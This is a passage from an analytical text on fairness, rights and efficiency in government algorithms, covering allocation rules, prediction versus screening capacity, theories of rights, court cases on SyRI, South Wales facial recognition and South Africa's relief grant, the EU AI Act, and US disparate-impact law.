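Weights can also apply to categories of people instead of individuals. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two ways of using categories to share out a limited service. In ranked allocation, the agency serves everyone in the top category before it moves to the next. When too few places remain for a whole category, everyone in it has an equal chance of getting one. In weighted allocation, each category gets a fixed share of the places. If there are *B* places, and category *i* has *n*ᵢ people and a share *s*ᵢ, each person in it has a *s*ᵢ*B* ÷ *n*ᵢ chance of getting a place, up to 1.

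Under ranked allocation in the housing example, a shortage of places affects high-need applicants last. With 550 places, the city houses all 100 high-need applicants and half of the other 900. With 100 places, it houses all the high-need applicants and no one else, and with 10, it houses one in ten of the high-need applicants.

| Places | Share of A housed | Share of B housed | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of A's share to B's |
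|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 60% | 53% | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 20% | 5.7% | 14.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.6% | 1.4 | 3.5 |

When the city cuts its places from 550 to 100, both measures of inequality get worse. After a further cut to 10, the gap falls by nine-tenths while the ratio stays the same. The gap shrinks only because the city now houses hardly anyone, so an official who tracked only the gap might wrongly report a success. The gap is still useful because it reflects how many people the difference affects. To house equal shares of both groups, the city would have to move 30 places from A to B when it has 100, but only 3 when it has 10.

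Moon and Guha argue that officials tend to see the small absolute gap between groups' chances of getting help, while people waiting for help may feel the ratio between those chances. Their example uses shelter data from a large North American city in October 2024 and supposes that the city ranks families above single adults. If 5 per cent of shelter residents got housing, 5.5 per cent of refugees and 4.4 per cent of other residents would receive it. The gap is about one percentage point, but a refugee's chance is 26 per cent higher. Refugees are ahead only because a larger share of them are in families. A weighted allocation of 70 per cent to families and 30 per cent to single adults would reduce the relative difference to 13 per cent. The claim about how people feel is plausible, but the study relied on a model and did not ask anyone in a shelter.

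The paper also finds that under ranked allocation, ratios between groups can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink. In the housing example, however, the ratio stops at 3.5. Once only high-need people get places, the ratio depends entirely on how common high need is in each group (20 per cent of A and 5.7 per cent of B). If only 4 of B's 700 members were high-need, the ratio would reach 35. Scarcity therefore produces extreme ratios where a group is almost absent from the top category. An agency can check for this before launching a ranking system by counting how many members of each group are in each category.

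Weighted allocation keeps the ratio lower. Suppose the city reserves 70 per cent of its places for high-need applicants and 30 per cent for the rest. With 100 places, it would house 50 people from each group, and the ratio would fall from 3.5 to 2.3. But 30 high-need applicants would go without while 30 low-need applicants moved in. With 550 places, the rule in its simplest form would set aside 385 for only 100 high-need people and leave 285 empty. A real agency would presumably reassign them, but Moon and Guha's basic model does not allow this.

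At every budget, a high-need applicant from A has the same chance as a high-need applicant from B, so the ratio of 3.5 also does not mean that the city treats like cases differently. The whole difference comes from how need is spread between the groups. Whether that difference is fair depends on whether the assessments are accurate and on what the city thinks it owes to people in low need, and the ratio measures neither.

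### Serving more people or predicting better

In the example, 90 high-need applicants go without housing because the city has only 10 places. The city already knows exactly who they are, so a better model would not help house any of them. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study the more usual situation, in which an agency has too little capacity and also predicts imperfectly. They ask whether it should expand its capacity or improve its predictions.

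They judge an agency by the share of the worst-off that it reaches when it screens people in order of predicted need. They measure the quality of the predictions by *R*², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model accounts for, which runs from 0 to 1. They then calculate a "prediction-access ratio":

PAR = extra share reached by expanding screening ÷ extra share reached by improving prediction

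If the ratio is above 1, screening another 1 per cent of the population reaches more of the worst-off than raising *R*² by 0.01.

In a mathematical model with bell-shaped distributions, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that a small expansion of screening does at least as much good as an equal improvement in prediction when *R*² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off group makes up 3 to 50 per cent of the population, and the agency cannot screen more people than that group contains. When capacity is very small, the advantage of expanding it becomes very large. Prediction matters more when the model explains almost nothing, because a slight improvement then helps a lot. It also matters more when the model is almost perfect and the agency can screen exactly as many people as need help, because a further improvement then removes the last mistakes.

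The researchers tested these results on records of about 274,500 German jobseekers. They trained a model to predict how long each person would be out of work. The model had an *R*² of 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. Germany counts unemployment as long-term after a year, and about 15 per cent of cases last that long. The study's results for 100,000 cases would be roughly as follows.

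| Cases screened | Long-term cases found, out of 15,000 | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,200 | 28% |
| 25,000 | 8,400 | 56% |
| 40,000 | 11,250 | 75% |

To find three-quarters of the long-term unemployed, the employment service would have to screen 40,000 cases, 25,000 more than the 15,000 it is looking for. Returns also diminish, with the first 10,000 screenings finding 4,200 people and the last 15,000 only 2,850. Even so, with this model and a limited number of screenings, adding capacity helped more than an equal improvement in *R*².

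A short decision tree, a list of yes-or-no questions that fits on one sheet of paper, did almost as well as the researchers' model. It found between 1 and 8 per cent fewer of the people at risk, depending on how many people the service screened. The service could make up that difference with extra interviews, and caseworkers could see why the tree had selected someone.

These comparisons are in percentage points, but an agency also has to consider costs. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues recommend expanding screening when its cost, divided by the cost of an equal improvement in prediction, is below the PAR. Suppose the PAR is 2 and screening another 1 per cent of jobseekers takes 1,000 interviews at €50 each, or €50,000. The agency should then pay for more interviews unless it can raise *R*² by 0.01 for less than €25,000. A cheap source of better data could therefore make improving the model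 the better choice. Interviews also cost money every year, whereas some improvements to a model are paid for only once.

The study also assumes that screening does no harm to people who turn out not to need help. That is reasonable if screening means an offer of job coaching. Of the 40,000 people in the table's last row, 28,750 would have found work within a year anyway, and most would lose little from an extra meeting. If a fraud unit or a child welfare office expanded its screening in the same way, those 28,750 people would face an investigation, and the harm to them could easily outweigh the benefit of finding more cases.

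## Rights as limits on what a system may do

A weighted sum of gains and losses can justify harming one person whenever enough other people gain, and raising that person's welfare weight only raises the gain required. Rights are meant to prevent this. If a woman has a right to a benefit, an agency that wrongly refuses her cannot defend the refusal by showing that it spent the savings on something better.

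Suppose an agency must choose between two fraud-control programmes. Programme A would recover $10 million a year but deny benefits to 10,000 people who are entitled to them. Programme B would recover $4 million and deny benefits to 500 entitled people. Philosophers disagree about how those denials should affect the choice, and their theories would lead a designer to build different systems.

### Four accounts of a right

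Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal and are not part of the goal. He contrasts this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which would minimise total violations and so let officials violate one person's rights to prevent several other violations. A designer who followed Nozick would leave rights out of the objective and search only among options that violate nobody's rights. If people have a right not to lose a benefit they are owed, both programmes are forbidden, and A would be forbidden even if it recovered a billion dollars. Nozick left open whether a constraint could be violated to prevent a catastrophe.

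Nozick's own list of rights would not help a benefit agency. He believed in rights against force, theft and fraud but not in a right to welfare, and he compared taxing earnings to forced labour. A designer can still borrow the structure of his theory and take the list of rights from a constitution or a benefits statute.

Ronald Dworkin argues in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that rights are trumps, meaning that a government that denies someone a right needs a better reason than a benefit to the community as a whole, such as another person's competing right or an emergency. A designer who agreed would examine the reasons for choosing a programme as well as its results. On this view, the extra $6 million that A recovers cannot justify 9,500 more wrongful denials, because it is a benefit to the community. An official who wanted A would have to show, for example, that without the money the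 agency could not pay other people what it owed them.

In *Rights and Agency* (1982), Amartya Sen objects that a side constraint gives people no reason to stop violations by others. In his example, a racist gang plans to beat up Ali, a London shopkeeper, and his friend Donna can warn him only by breaking into another man's room to find out where he is. A strict constraint would forbid the break-in, even to prevent the beating. Sen prefers a "goal rights system", which counts violations among the outcomes that people should try to reduce. A designer who followed him would give wrongful denials a heavy weight in the objective. The designer would also count violations that the agency did not commit but could prevent, such as a bank's mistake that leaves a claimant without money.

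Robert Alexy's account is the closest to what European judges do. In *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985), he treats most rights as principles that a state must satisfy as far as circumstances allow. A measure that interferes with a right must help achieve a legitimate aim (suitability), and there must be no milder measure that would achieve that aim equally well (necessity). The aim must also be important enough to justify the interference (balancing). Programme A would fail the necessity test if a phone call before each denial could prevent most of the mistakes and still recover $10 million. If Programme B were the only alternative, A would pass that test because B recovers less, and the decision would depend on balancing.

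Alexy later expressed balancing as a formula:

*W* = (*I*₁ × *A*₁ × *R*₁) ÷ (*I*₂ × *A*₂ × *R*₂)

Here *I*₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, *A*₁ is the right's importance in the abstract, and *R*₁ is how reliable the evidence of interference is. The denominator has the same quantities for the state's aim, except that *I*₂ is the damage to that aim if the state does not act. Interference scores 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. Evidence scores 1 if certain, ½ if plausible and ¼ if not evidently false. The right prevails when *W* is above 1.

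Suppose an agency stops people's payments while it checks them for fraud. The interference is serious and certain, while the expected damage from fraud is moderate and the evidence for it is only plausible. If the abstract weights are equal, *W* is 4 ÷ (2 × ½), or 4, and the agency must not stop the payments. If it keeps paying during the check, the interference is light and *W* falls to 1, a tie that Alexy leaves to the legislature.

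The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that rights lose their priority once judges weigh them like other goods. Using numbers does not resolve this objection, since somebody still has to decide whether a lost month of benefit is "serious" or "moderate". But officials who use the formula must state how strong their evidence is, which many of the agencies that defended fraud systems had never done.

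### A penalty, a cap and a guarantee

A designer can write a right into a system as a penalty for each violation, a cap on the number of violations, or a guarantee to each individual.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Money recovered | $10 million | $4 million |
| Wrongful denials | 10,000 | 500 |
| Score with a penalty of $500 per denial | $5 million | $3.75 million |
| Score with a penalty of $1,000 per denial | $0 | $3.5 million |
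| Meets a cap of 1,000 denials | No | Yes |

A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the programme's score for each wrongful denial. This fits Sen's view of violations as bad outcomes to reduce. At $500 per denial, the agency chooses A. It switches to B only when the penalty exceeds about $632, which is the extra $6 million A recovers divided by its extra 9,500 denials. A large enough gain can therefore outweigh any fixed penalty. If A recovered $100 million, the penalty would have to exceed about $10,100 for the agency to choose B.

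A cap of 1,000 wrongful denials rules out A, however much it recovers. But the cap limits only the total, so it doesn't protect any particular person. An agency using B could meet it even if all 500 wrongful denials fell on disabled claimants, and the cap would give it no reason to reduce 500 to 100. The agency also needs to check a random sample of denials to find out how many are wrongful. If it counts only successful appeals, it can meet the cap by making appeals harder.

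Under either device, B still wrongly denies the benefit to 500 people, who are no less entitled to it because the total is below 1,000. An individual guarantee gives each of them reasons for the decision, a hearing, and a remedy if the agency was wrong. Since the agency does not know which denials are mistakes, it has to offer reasons and a hearing to everyone it denies. The reasons must also be specific enough to contest. For example, a claimant told that she received $700 on 3 March might show that it was a loan, but she cannot answer a letter that only says the system rated her as high risk.

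A guarantee can change which programme makes financial sense. Suppose each wrongful denial withholds $700 from the claimant, and the agency counts that money as "recovered". If the agency finds and repays everyone it wronged, it keeps $3 million under A and $3.65 million under B. If only one in five gets the money back because the rest never appeal, it keeps $8.6 million under A and $3.93 million under B. An agency that waits for people to complain can therefore still gain financially from wrongful denials.

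### The problem of risk

A designer who treats a right as absolute has to deal with uncertainty about whether an action would violate it. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop him is to shoot him. Suppose shooting him is permissible if he intends to kill them but absolutely forbidden if he is innocent, and nobody can be sure which is true.

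A rule that forbids shooting whenever the target might be innocent would forbid all shooting. By the same reasoning, no court could imprison anyone, because any trial might convict an innocent person, and no agency could refuse a claim, because any decision rule might refuse someone who is entitled. A benefit agency could avoid wrongful refusals by paying everyone who applies, but it would have to give up its eligibility rules. A child welfare office has no such option, because it risks violating a family's rights if it investigates and a child's rights if it does not.

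An absolutist could instead forbid an act only when the chance of a violation is above some limit, such as 5 per cent. Jackson and Smith show that this leads to a contradiction when there are two skiers. If each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, shooting either one is permissible. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.8 per cent, so shooting both is forbidden. The same problem arises on a much larger scale in government systems. If an agency makes 1,000 denials, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, every denial is within the limit, but the chance that the agency will wrong somebody is more than 99.99 per cent.

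Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that rights belong to individuals, so the limit should apply to the risk that each person faces. No one has a right to a system that wrongs nobody. This removes the contradiction, but it ignores the size of the system. A 1 per cent risk would be as acceptable in a million denials as in a thousand, although the larger system would wrong about 10,000 people. An agency that accepts this reply therefore still has a reason to cap the total number of people wronged as well.

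Dworkin gave another answer in his discussion of mistaken convictions in *A Matter of Principle* (1985). He argued that innocent people have a right to procedures that give proper weight to the moral harm of punishing the innocent, and the same weight in their case as in everyone else's, but no right to the most accurate trial money could buy. By that standard, B's 500 mistakes might be acceptable if preventing them would cost far more than the public spends to avoid similar harm elsewhere. A fraud unit that gives no weight to the harm of a false accusation violates the right even before it accuses anyone.

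Designers can also apply strict constraints to conduct that the agency fully controls. An agency cannot guarantee that it will never refuse an entitled person, but it can guarantee reasons and time to reply before it stops a payment, and programmers can make the software enforce this. However, officials may follow a procedure perfectly and still be wrong most of the time, as happened with Michigan's unread fraud questionnaires. A strict rule on procedure therefore works only if the agency also measures its errors.

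The remaining option is to give up absolute rights and attach a very large but finite penalty to each violation. Risk is then easy to handle, because a 1 per cent chance of a violation counts for a hundredth of the penalty. But a large enough gain can then outweigh the right again.

### SyRI in the Netherlands

Judges in the leading cases on government automation have relied more on tests like Alexy's than on absolute limits. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, but lets a state interfere with it if the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for one of the purposes the article lists. Judges interpret "necessary" to include a requirement that the interference be proportionate.

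Civil society groups relied on this right when they challenged SyRI, a system that combined records from Dutch public bodies to find people worth investigating for benefit or tax fraud. The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that the state's aim was strong enough. The claimants did not dispute the state's estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. They argued that SyRI had produced no useful results, but the court applied a lenient version of the suitability test, under which the state did not have to prove beforehand that the system worked.

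The legislation failed at the balancing step. It let SyRI draw on 17 categories of data, so broad that the judges found it hard to imagine personal data that would not qualify. An inspectorate gave people points for risk indicators and reported those who passed a cut-off. The state kept the indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour. A report could stay on a register for two years, but officials had no duty to tell the person about it. The state had used SyRI only in "problem" districts, and the judges could not tell whether the model was biased against poorer people or immigrants because they had not seen it. No independent body had to check in advance whether a project needed so much data.

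The court seems to have objected to SyRI's lack of an individual guarantee, since people could hardly contest a report that they did not know about and that rested on secret criteria. It did not find that SyRI had falsely accused anyone. *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the Hague District Court's public summary, calls the system's use "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". But the judges did not forbid risk profiling in general or order the state to publish the model, so a narrower system with better safeguards might have survived.

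### Facial recognition in South Wales

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought a case on the same right in Britain, but the system failed at a different step. South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist that included suspects and missing or vulnerable people. If there was no match, the software deleted the image. The police used the system about 50 times between 2017 and 2019, with watchlists of 400 to 800 people, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Bridges was near the cameras twice and was not on a watchlist.

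According to the press summary of *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the police's use of facial recognition cameras was not "in accordance with the law". No rule clearly set out who could go on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras, which left too much to the discretion of individual officers. The court also found the data protection assessment deficient, because it was based on the assumption that the cameras did not infringe anyone's privacy.

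The police won on proportionality. The judges compared the potentially great benefits of the system with its minor effect on Bridges. This comparison looks uneven because it sets the benefits of a whole policing programme against the brief scan of one man's face. In the full judgment, however, the judges refused to multiply the effect by the number of people scanned, and said that a very slight impact does not become weightier because others experience it too. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch could defend this approach, since it assesses each person's claim separately. The difficulty is again that it ignores the size of the system, so half a million scans count for no more than one.

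Bridges also won on equality. British public bodies must consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes, and the police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The Court of Appeal noted that there was no clear evidence of bias, but the failure to check was itself unlawful. The main faults were missing rules and checks, so the police could correct them and resume live facial recognition, which they did in 2022.

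### The South African relief grant

The Welsh case concerned privacy and equality, and the Dutch case concerned privacy, while the South African case is about a right to receive something. Section 27 of the constitution gives everyone a right of access to social security, including assistance for people who cannot support themselves. The state must take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to realise this right progressively. Section 9 protects equality.

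South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant began during the pandemic in 2020 and now pays R370 a month, about $23, to working-age adults with little or no income. From April 2022 people could apply only online. The social security agency checked applicants against government databases and their bank records, and relied on the bank records when the two disagreed. An applicant who received more than the income limit, later R624 a month, did not qualify, even if the money was a gift, a loan or meant for somebody else. Applicants could appeal but could not submit new evidence.

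Between March and April 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The new system cannot have caused all of this drop, because the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350. The limit rose to R624 only after another legal challenge. A 2021 report by researchers and Treasury staff, which the campaigners cited, is better evidence against the databases themselves. It found that the unemployment records were one to two years old and suggested that the system was wrongly rejecting about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people.

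The state said it aimed to prevent fraud, waste and payments to people who did not qualify. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, High Court judge Twala (2025) accepted that public money needs such safeguards but ruled against the system because its measures were unreasonable. Many of the people the grant was meant for had no smartphone or internet access, and both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. The bank check ignored the reason for a deposit. Twala also concluded that officials were using these obstacles to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people were eligible but had budgeted for 10.5 million at most.

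He ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices and new evidence on appeal. He defined income as regular money from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular money that a person has a legal right to receive. He told the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit. He also ordered a plan to address the 10 to 15 per cent of successful applicants who did not get their money each month.

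The most contestable part of the judgment is the decision to strike down the bank and database checks altogether. The regulations would still allow a declaration from the applicant and a questionnaire, but the Treasury argued that without the bank check the grant would in effect go to everyone who applied. The campaigners had proposed a milder remedy, in which the agency would ignore the bank results until it had fixed the faults and satisfied the court. That would have protected applicants in the meantime and still allowed a check that could distinguish wages from a loan. Twala's finding about the officials' motives is also open to challenge, because he inferred it partly from the effects of the rules and the Treasury denied it.

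The government appealed. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026 the Treasury put the cost of compliance at R93 billion to R139 billion a year. That range depends on how far the grant and the income limit rise, so it is not the cost of allowing people to apply in person. A lawyer for the agency said that having people process the roughly 15 million people on the system would cause "administrative paralysis". Jason Brickhill, for the campaigners, replied that only the minority who could not apply online would need help in person. He also argued that a government that wants fewer recipients should change the eligibility criteria openly. This argument is strong because voters can judge a published income limit but cannot easily see how many eligible people a faulty database excludes.

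The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved its decision. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026 and that the government was delaying a permanent income support policy until it did. About 8 million people receive the SRD grant.

The grant system uses fixed checks rather than a learned model, but the case may affect both kinds of system. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley argues in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves, but that governments must monitor whether they meet constitutional standards. He is not a neutral observer, because he is a director of the Global Center on AI Governance, which the appeal court admitted as a friend of the court, a non-party that offers arguments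 (Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026)).

### What the EU AI Act bans and what it asks agencies to assess

The three cases came to court after people had lived with the systems for months or years. The European Union's AI Act is meant to apply earlier, through some outright bans and a longer list of duties for "high-risk" systems.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans social scoring, in which AI evaluates or classifies people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics and gives them a score that leads to unfavourable treatment. The ban applies if the treatment occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or if it is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. It covers public bodies and companies, and has applied since 2 February 2025.

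The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring has the form of a side constraint, because no amount of recovered money makes a banned practice lawful. But officials must judge what is "disproportionate" to decide whether a system is banned, so much of the balancing happens when they apply the definition. An ordinary fraud model that uses income and payment records would probably be allowed. European Commission guidelines from February 2025 give an example of a prohibited practice in which a welfare agency estimates fraud risk from irrelevant facts, such as a spouse's nationality or a person's behaviour on social media.

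Article 27 requires a public body to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses most kinds of high-risk system, including those used to decide who is eligible for public benefits or to reduce or reclaim them. The body must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect and how it could harm them. It must also plan for human oversight, complaints and what to do if the harm occurs, and send the results to a regulator. The duty resembles the one that South Wales Police broke, since it requires officials to look for harm. But Article 27 does not set a maximum error rate or require an agency to abandon a system when it finds a serious risk.

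Agencies were due to start these assessments in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national regulators were not ready and compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the first three sections of the high-risk chapter, which include Article 27. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply. A benefit claimant in 2026 is therefore protected by the social scoring ban and data protection law, but cannot yet count on an impact assessment.

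The amendments did make it easier to check for bias. Developers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council extended that permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems, with the same safeguards. In giving their reasons, they mentioned eligibility and risk-scoring tools that could keep some groups out of public services. Agencies now have less reason to say that privacy law prevents them from looking for unequal treatment.

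### The American retreat from disparate impact

In the United States, the federal government has moved away from requiring such checks. American law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, where a rule falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification, regardless of intent. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a company required a diploma and test scores that excluded many Black workers and had no proven connection to the job.

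A typical case has three steps. The person suing shows that a practice causes a disparity, the organisation shows that it needs the practice, and the person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. The last step suits predictive models well because developers can often build many versions with similar accuracy. The ACLU team found this when it retrained the Allegheny model without probation records.

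President Trump's April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directed agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they could and to give its enforcement low priority. That December the Justice Department removed the discriminatory-effects provisions from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money, including many state and local welfare, housing and police agencies.

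The government argues that unequal results do not prove discrimination and that the threat of liability pushes organisations to decide by race so that their numbers look right. In its view, this violates the principle of equal treatment that civil rights law exists to protect. The department also argues that its Title VI rules went further than Congress had allowed, because the Supreme Court in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) treated the statute as forbidding only intentional discrimination.

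Civil rights groups reply that intent is very hard to prove and that people can hide it behind a neutral rule. Proving intent is even harder with software, since a model has none and its developers may never have considered race. The groups add that the law does not demand equal results, because an organisation can keep a practice that it needs. *Sandoval* also stopped private individuals from suing under the Title VI effects rules, which left enforcement to the government. When the government gives up that role, a family harmed by an unfair local model may have nobody to enforce the standard.

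The government's concern is reasonable where an agency would adjust individual scores by race or fill quotas to avoid a lawsuit. It is much weaker where the agency would choose a better target or remove a variable that adds little accuracy, because neither change requires officials to treat anyone differently by race. The IRS, for example, could change its audit target and still apply the same rule to every taxpayer.

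The retreat has limits because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers it too. Workers and tenants can therefore still sue, and some states have their own laws. But the constitution's equal protection clause generally requires proof of intent, and Title VI does not apply to federal agencies' own programmes, so Black taxpayers who challenged the IRS's audit rates would have had a difficult case even before 2025.

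## Whether efficiency, equity and rights conflict

The American dispute over disparate impact is partly about what an agency must give up to narrow a gap between groups. Both sides speak of a conflict between aims, but "conflict" can refer to any of three situations, which call for different responses.

Two standards conflict in principle if, in some possible case, no amount of money, data or skill could satisfy both. They conflict at the limit of what is achievable if an agency that has already chosen well among its options can do better on one only by doing worse on the other. The conflict is only apparent if the agency's present system is poor enough that a better design would improve both. An official who mistakes an apparent conflict for a real one will give up money or fairness that the agency could have kept.

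### The Pareto frontier

Suppose an agency has five ways to choose benefit claims for review. It scores each method on the money recovered and on how much more often honest claimants in one of two groups face a check than those in the other.

| Policy | Money recovered per year | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 8 |
| B | $9 million | 3 |
| C | $6 million | 1 |
| D | $7 million | 6 |
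| E | $5 million | 2 |

A policy is on the Pareto frontier if no other available policy is at least as good on both scores and better on one. A, B and C are on the frontier. D and E are not, because B recovers more money than D with a smaller gap, and C does the same relative to E. If the agency now uses D, the conflict between fairness and money is only apparent, since switching to B would improve both scores. The switch could still harm particular people, such as an honest claimant whom B selects but D would not.

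The conflict is real on the frontier, but the agency can calculate how much it costs to narrow the gap. Moving from A to B costs $1 million and narrows the gap by 5 points, or $200,000 a point. Moving from B to C costs $3 million and narrows it by 2 more points, or $1.5 million a point. An agency willing to pay up to $500,000 a point would choose B, though the table doesn't show whether that is the right limit.

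The frontier moves when the options change. If better records allowed a sixth policy that recovered $11 million with a gap of 2 points, A and B would both drop off the frontier. The frontier also depends on which outcomes the agency measures. In the tax audit study, audits selected using the target with the smaller racial gap found more unpaid tax but cost about ten times as much, so neither target was better on all three measures.

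A right that works as a constraint rules out policies instead of adding another score to weigh. Suppose B stops people's payments without notice and the law forbids this. The agency that would pay $500,000 a point now chooses A, so protecting the right makes the system less equal, widening the gap between groups from 3 points to 8. Before accepting that result, though, the agency should find out whether it could run B with notice and lose only a little money.

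### Sen's Paretian liberal

The best-known argument for a conflict in principle is in Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Sen asked what happens if society lets each person settle even one matter that is their own business, such as whether to sleep on their back or front.

His example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like it even more if Prude had to.

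| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book or nobody does, society's ranking of those two outcomes must follow his preference. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so society must rank "nobody" above "Prude". Lewd would rather read it than leave it unread, so society must rank "Lewd" above "nobody", and Lewd gets the book. But both men think it would be better for Prude to read it than for Lewd to, so the Pareto standard ranks "Prude" above "Lewd", which makes the ranking circular. Any choice either overrides one man's right or leaves both with an outcome that they agree is worse than another.

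Sen proved that the problem is not specific to this example. No method of collective choice can give an answer for every possible combination of preferences while also following every unanimous preference and letting at least two people each decide one question.

Critics have proposed several ways to avoid the conflict. The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested that people may trade their rights, so that Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd agreed not to. Both men would then get the outcome they prefer, and neither would have lost a right against his will. But someone would have to check that Prude was really reading, which is the kind of intrusion the right was supposed to prevent. Nozick replied that rights are not part of society's ranking. In his view, people exercise their rights first, and society chooses among the remaining options. This removes the circle, but it means giving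 up the claim that society should always do what everyone prefers.

Sen was willing to limit the Pareto standard. He also thought that liberty might depend less on voting rules than on people learning to respect each other's choices, because the circle arises only when people have strong wishes about other people's affairs. Later work suggests that redefining freedom does not easily remove the problem. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (List, 2004) finds a version of it in the republican account of freedom, in which people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. Mapping Ignorance describes a more recent proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the clash can return even if people understand the same events in different ways.

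Sen's theorem has less bearing on fraud detection than its title suggests, even though government agencies do meet voters with strong wishes about how benefit claimants live. The Pareto standard supports overriding a right only when everyone prefers the result, including the person whose right it is. A woman who wrongly loses her benefit does not prefer that, so the standard gives the agency no reason to take it from her. The usual clash in public-sector AI is between a right and the greatest total benefit, which can be pursued without anyone's consent, as when a programme recovers an extra $6 million by wrongly refusing thousands of people.

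### Can a concern for fairness make everyone worse off?

Sen would restrict the Pareto standard to protect rights, whereas Kaplow and Shavell would give up any principle that conflicts with it. A method of assessing policies is welfarist if it judges them only by how well off they leave people. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) set out to prove that every other method will, in some possible case, choose a policy that makes everyone worse off. Their case for leaving redistribution to the tax system relied on similar reasoning.

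Their proof can be applied to a benefit office choosing between two systems, one with hearings and one without. Each person is exactly as well off under either system, perhaps because the one without hearings pays faster. An official who thinks hearings matter in themselves prefers the system with hearings, and would change his mind only if the other system gave each person an extra $5. If it gave each person an extra $1 instead, everyone would be better off under it, but the official would still prefer the system with hearings.

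The argument needs four assumptions besides the Pareto standard. A single formula must give every possible situation a score. The formula must sometimes score two situations differently even though each person is equally well off in both. There must be some good, such as money, that everybody wants more of. The formula must be continuous in that good, meaning a small enough change in its amount changes the score only slightly.

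Kaplow and Shavell object only to valuing a hearing, a deserved punishment or an equal rate between groups apart from its effect on wellbeing. A welfarist can still care a great deal about distribution, and the Nash and maximin functions are both welfarist because they use only people's levels of wellbeing. If claimants resent losing money without a hearing, the resentment also counts because it lowers their wellbeing. The objection is a useful warning about parity rules in particular, since a fraud unit could satisfy one by investigating everyone, just as the city could by housing no one.

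In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), the legal scholar Howard Chang answered an earlier draft of the proof by describing theories of fairness that never violate the Pareto standard. Under one such theory, people are entitled to the fairest available option but may waive that entitlement if they all prefer something else. In the benefit office, people would keep the right to a hearing unless all of them preferred the extra dollar.

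This theory breaks the assumption of continuity, because a small payment to everyone can suddenly reverse the ranking. Kaplow and Shavell objected that a tiny saving in administrative costs could then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replied that this happens only when everyone agrees, and that a right people are free to give up is still a right. Chang's theory also breaks independence, the condition that the ranking of two options may not depend on whether a third is available. In Sen's example, Prude might agree to read the book only because Lewd could otherwise read it. If Lewd could not, Prude would have no reason to waive his right. Letting the third option matter seems quite natural when people bargain over their rights, though Kaplow and Shavell thought it absurd.

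Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Chang later pointed out a limit to the proof. Two societies could each judge policies purely by wellbeing but use different formulas, and facts unrelated to wellbeing could explain the difference. Ruling that out takes further assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but said that this did not matter for their purpose, because the principles they were criticising, such as that a punishment should fit the crime, apply to choices within one society.

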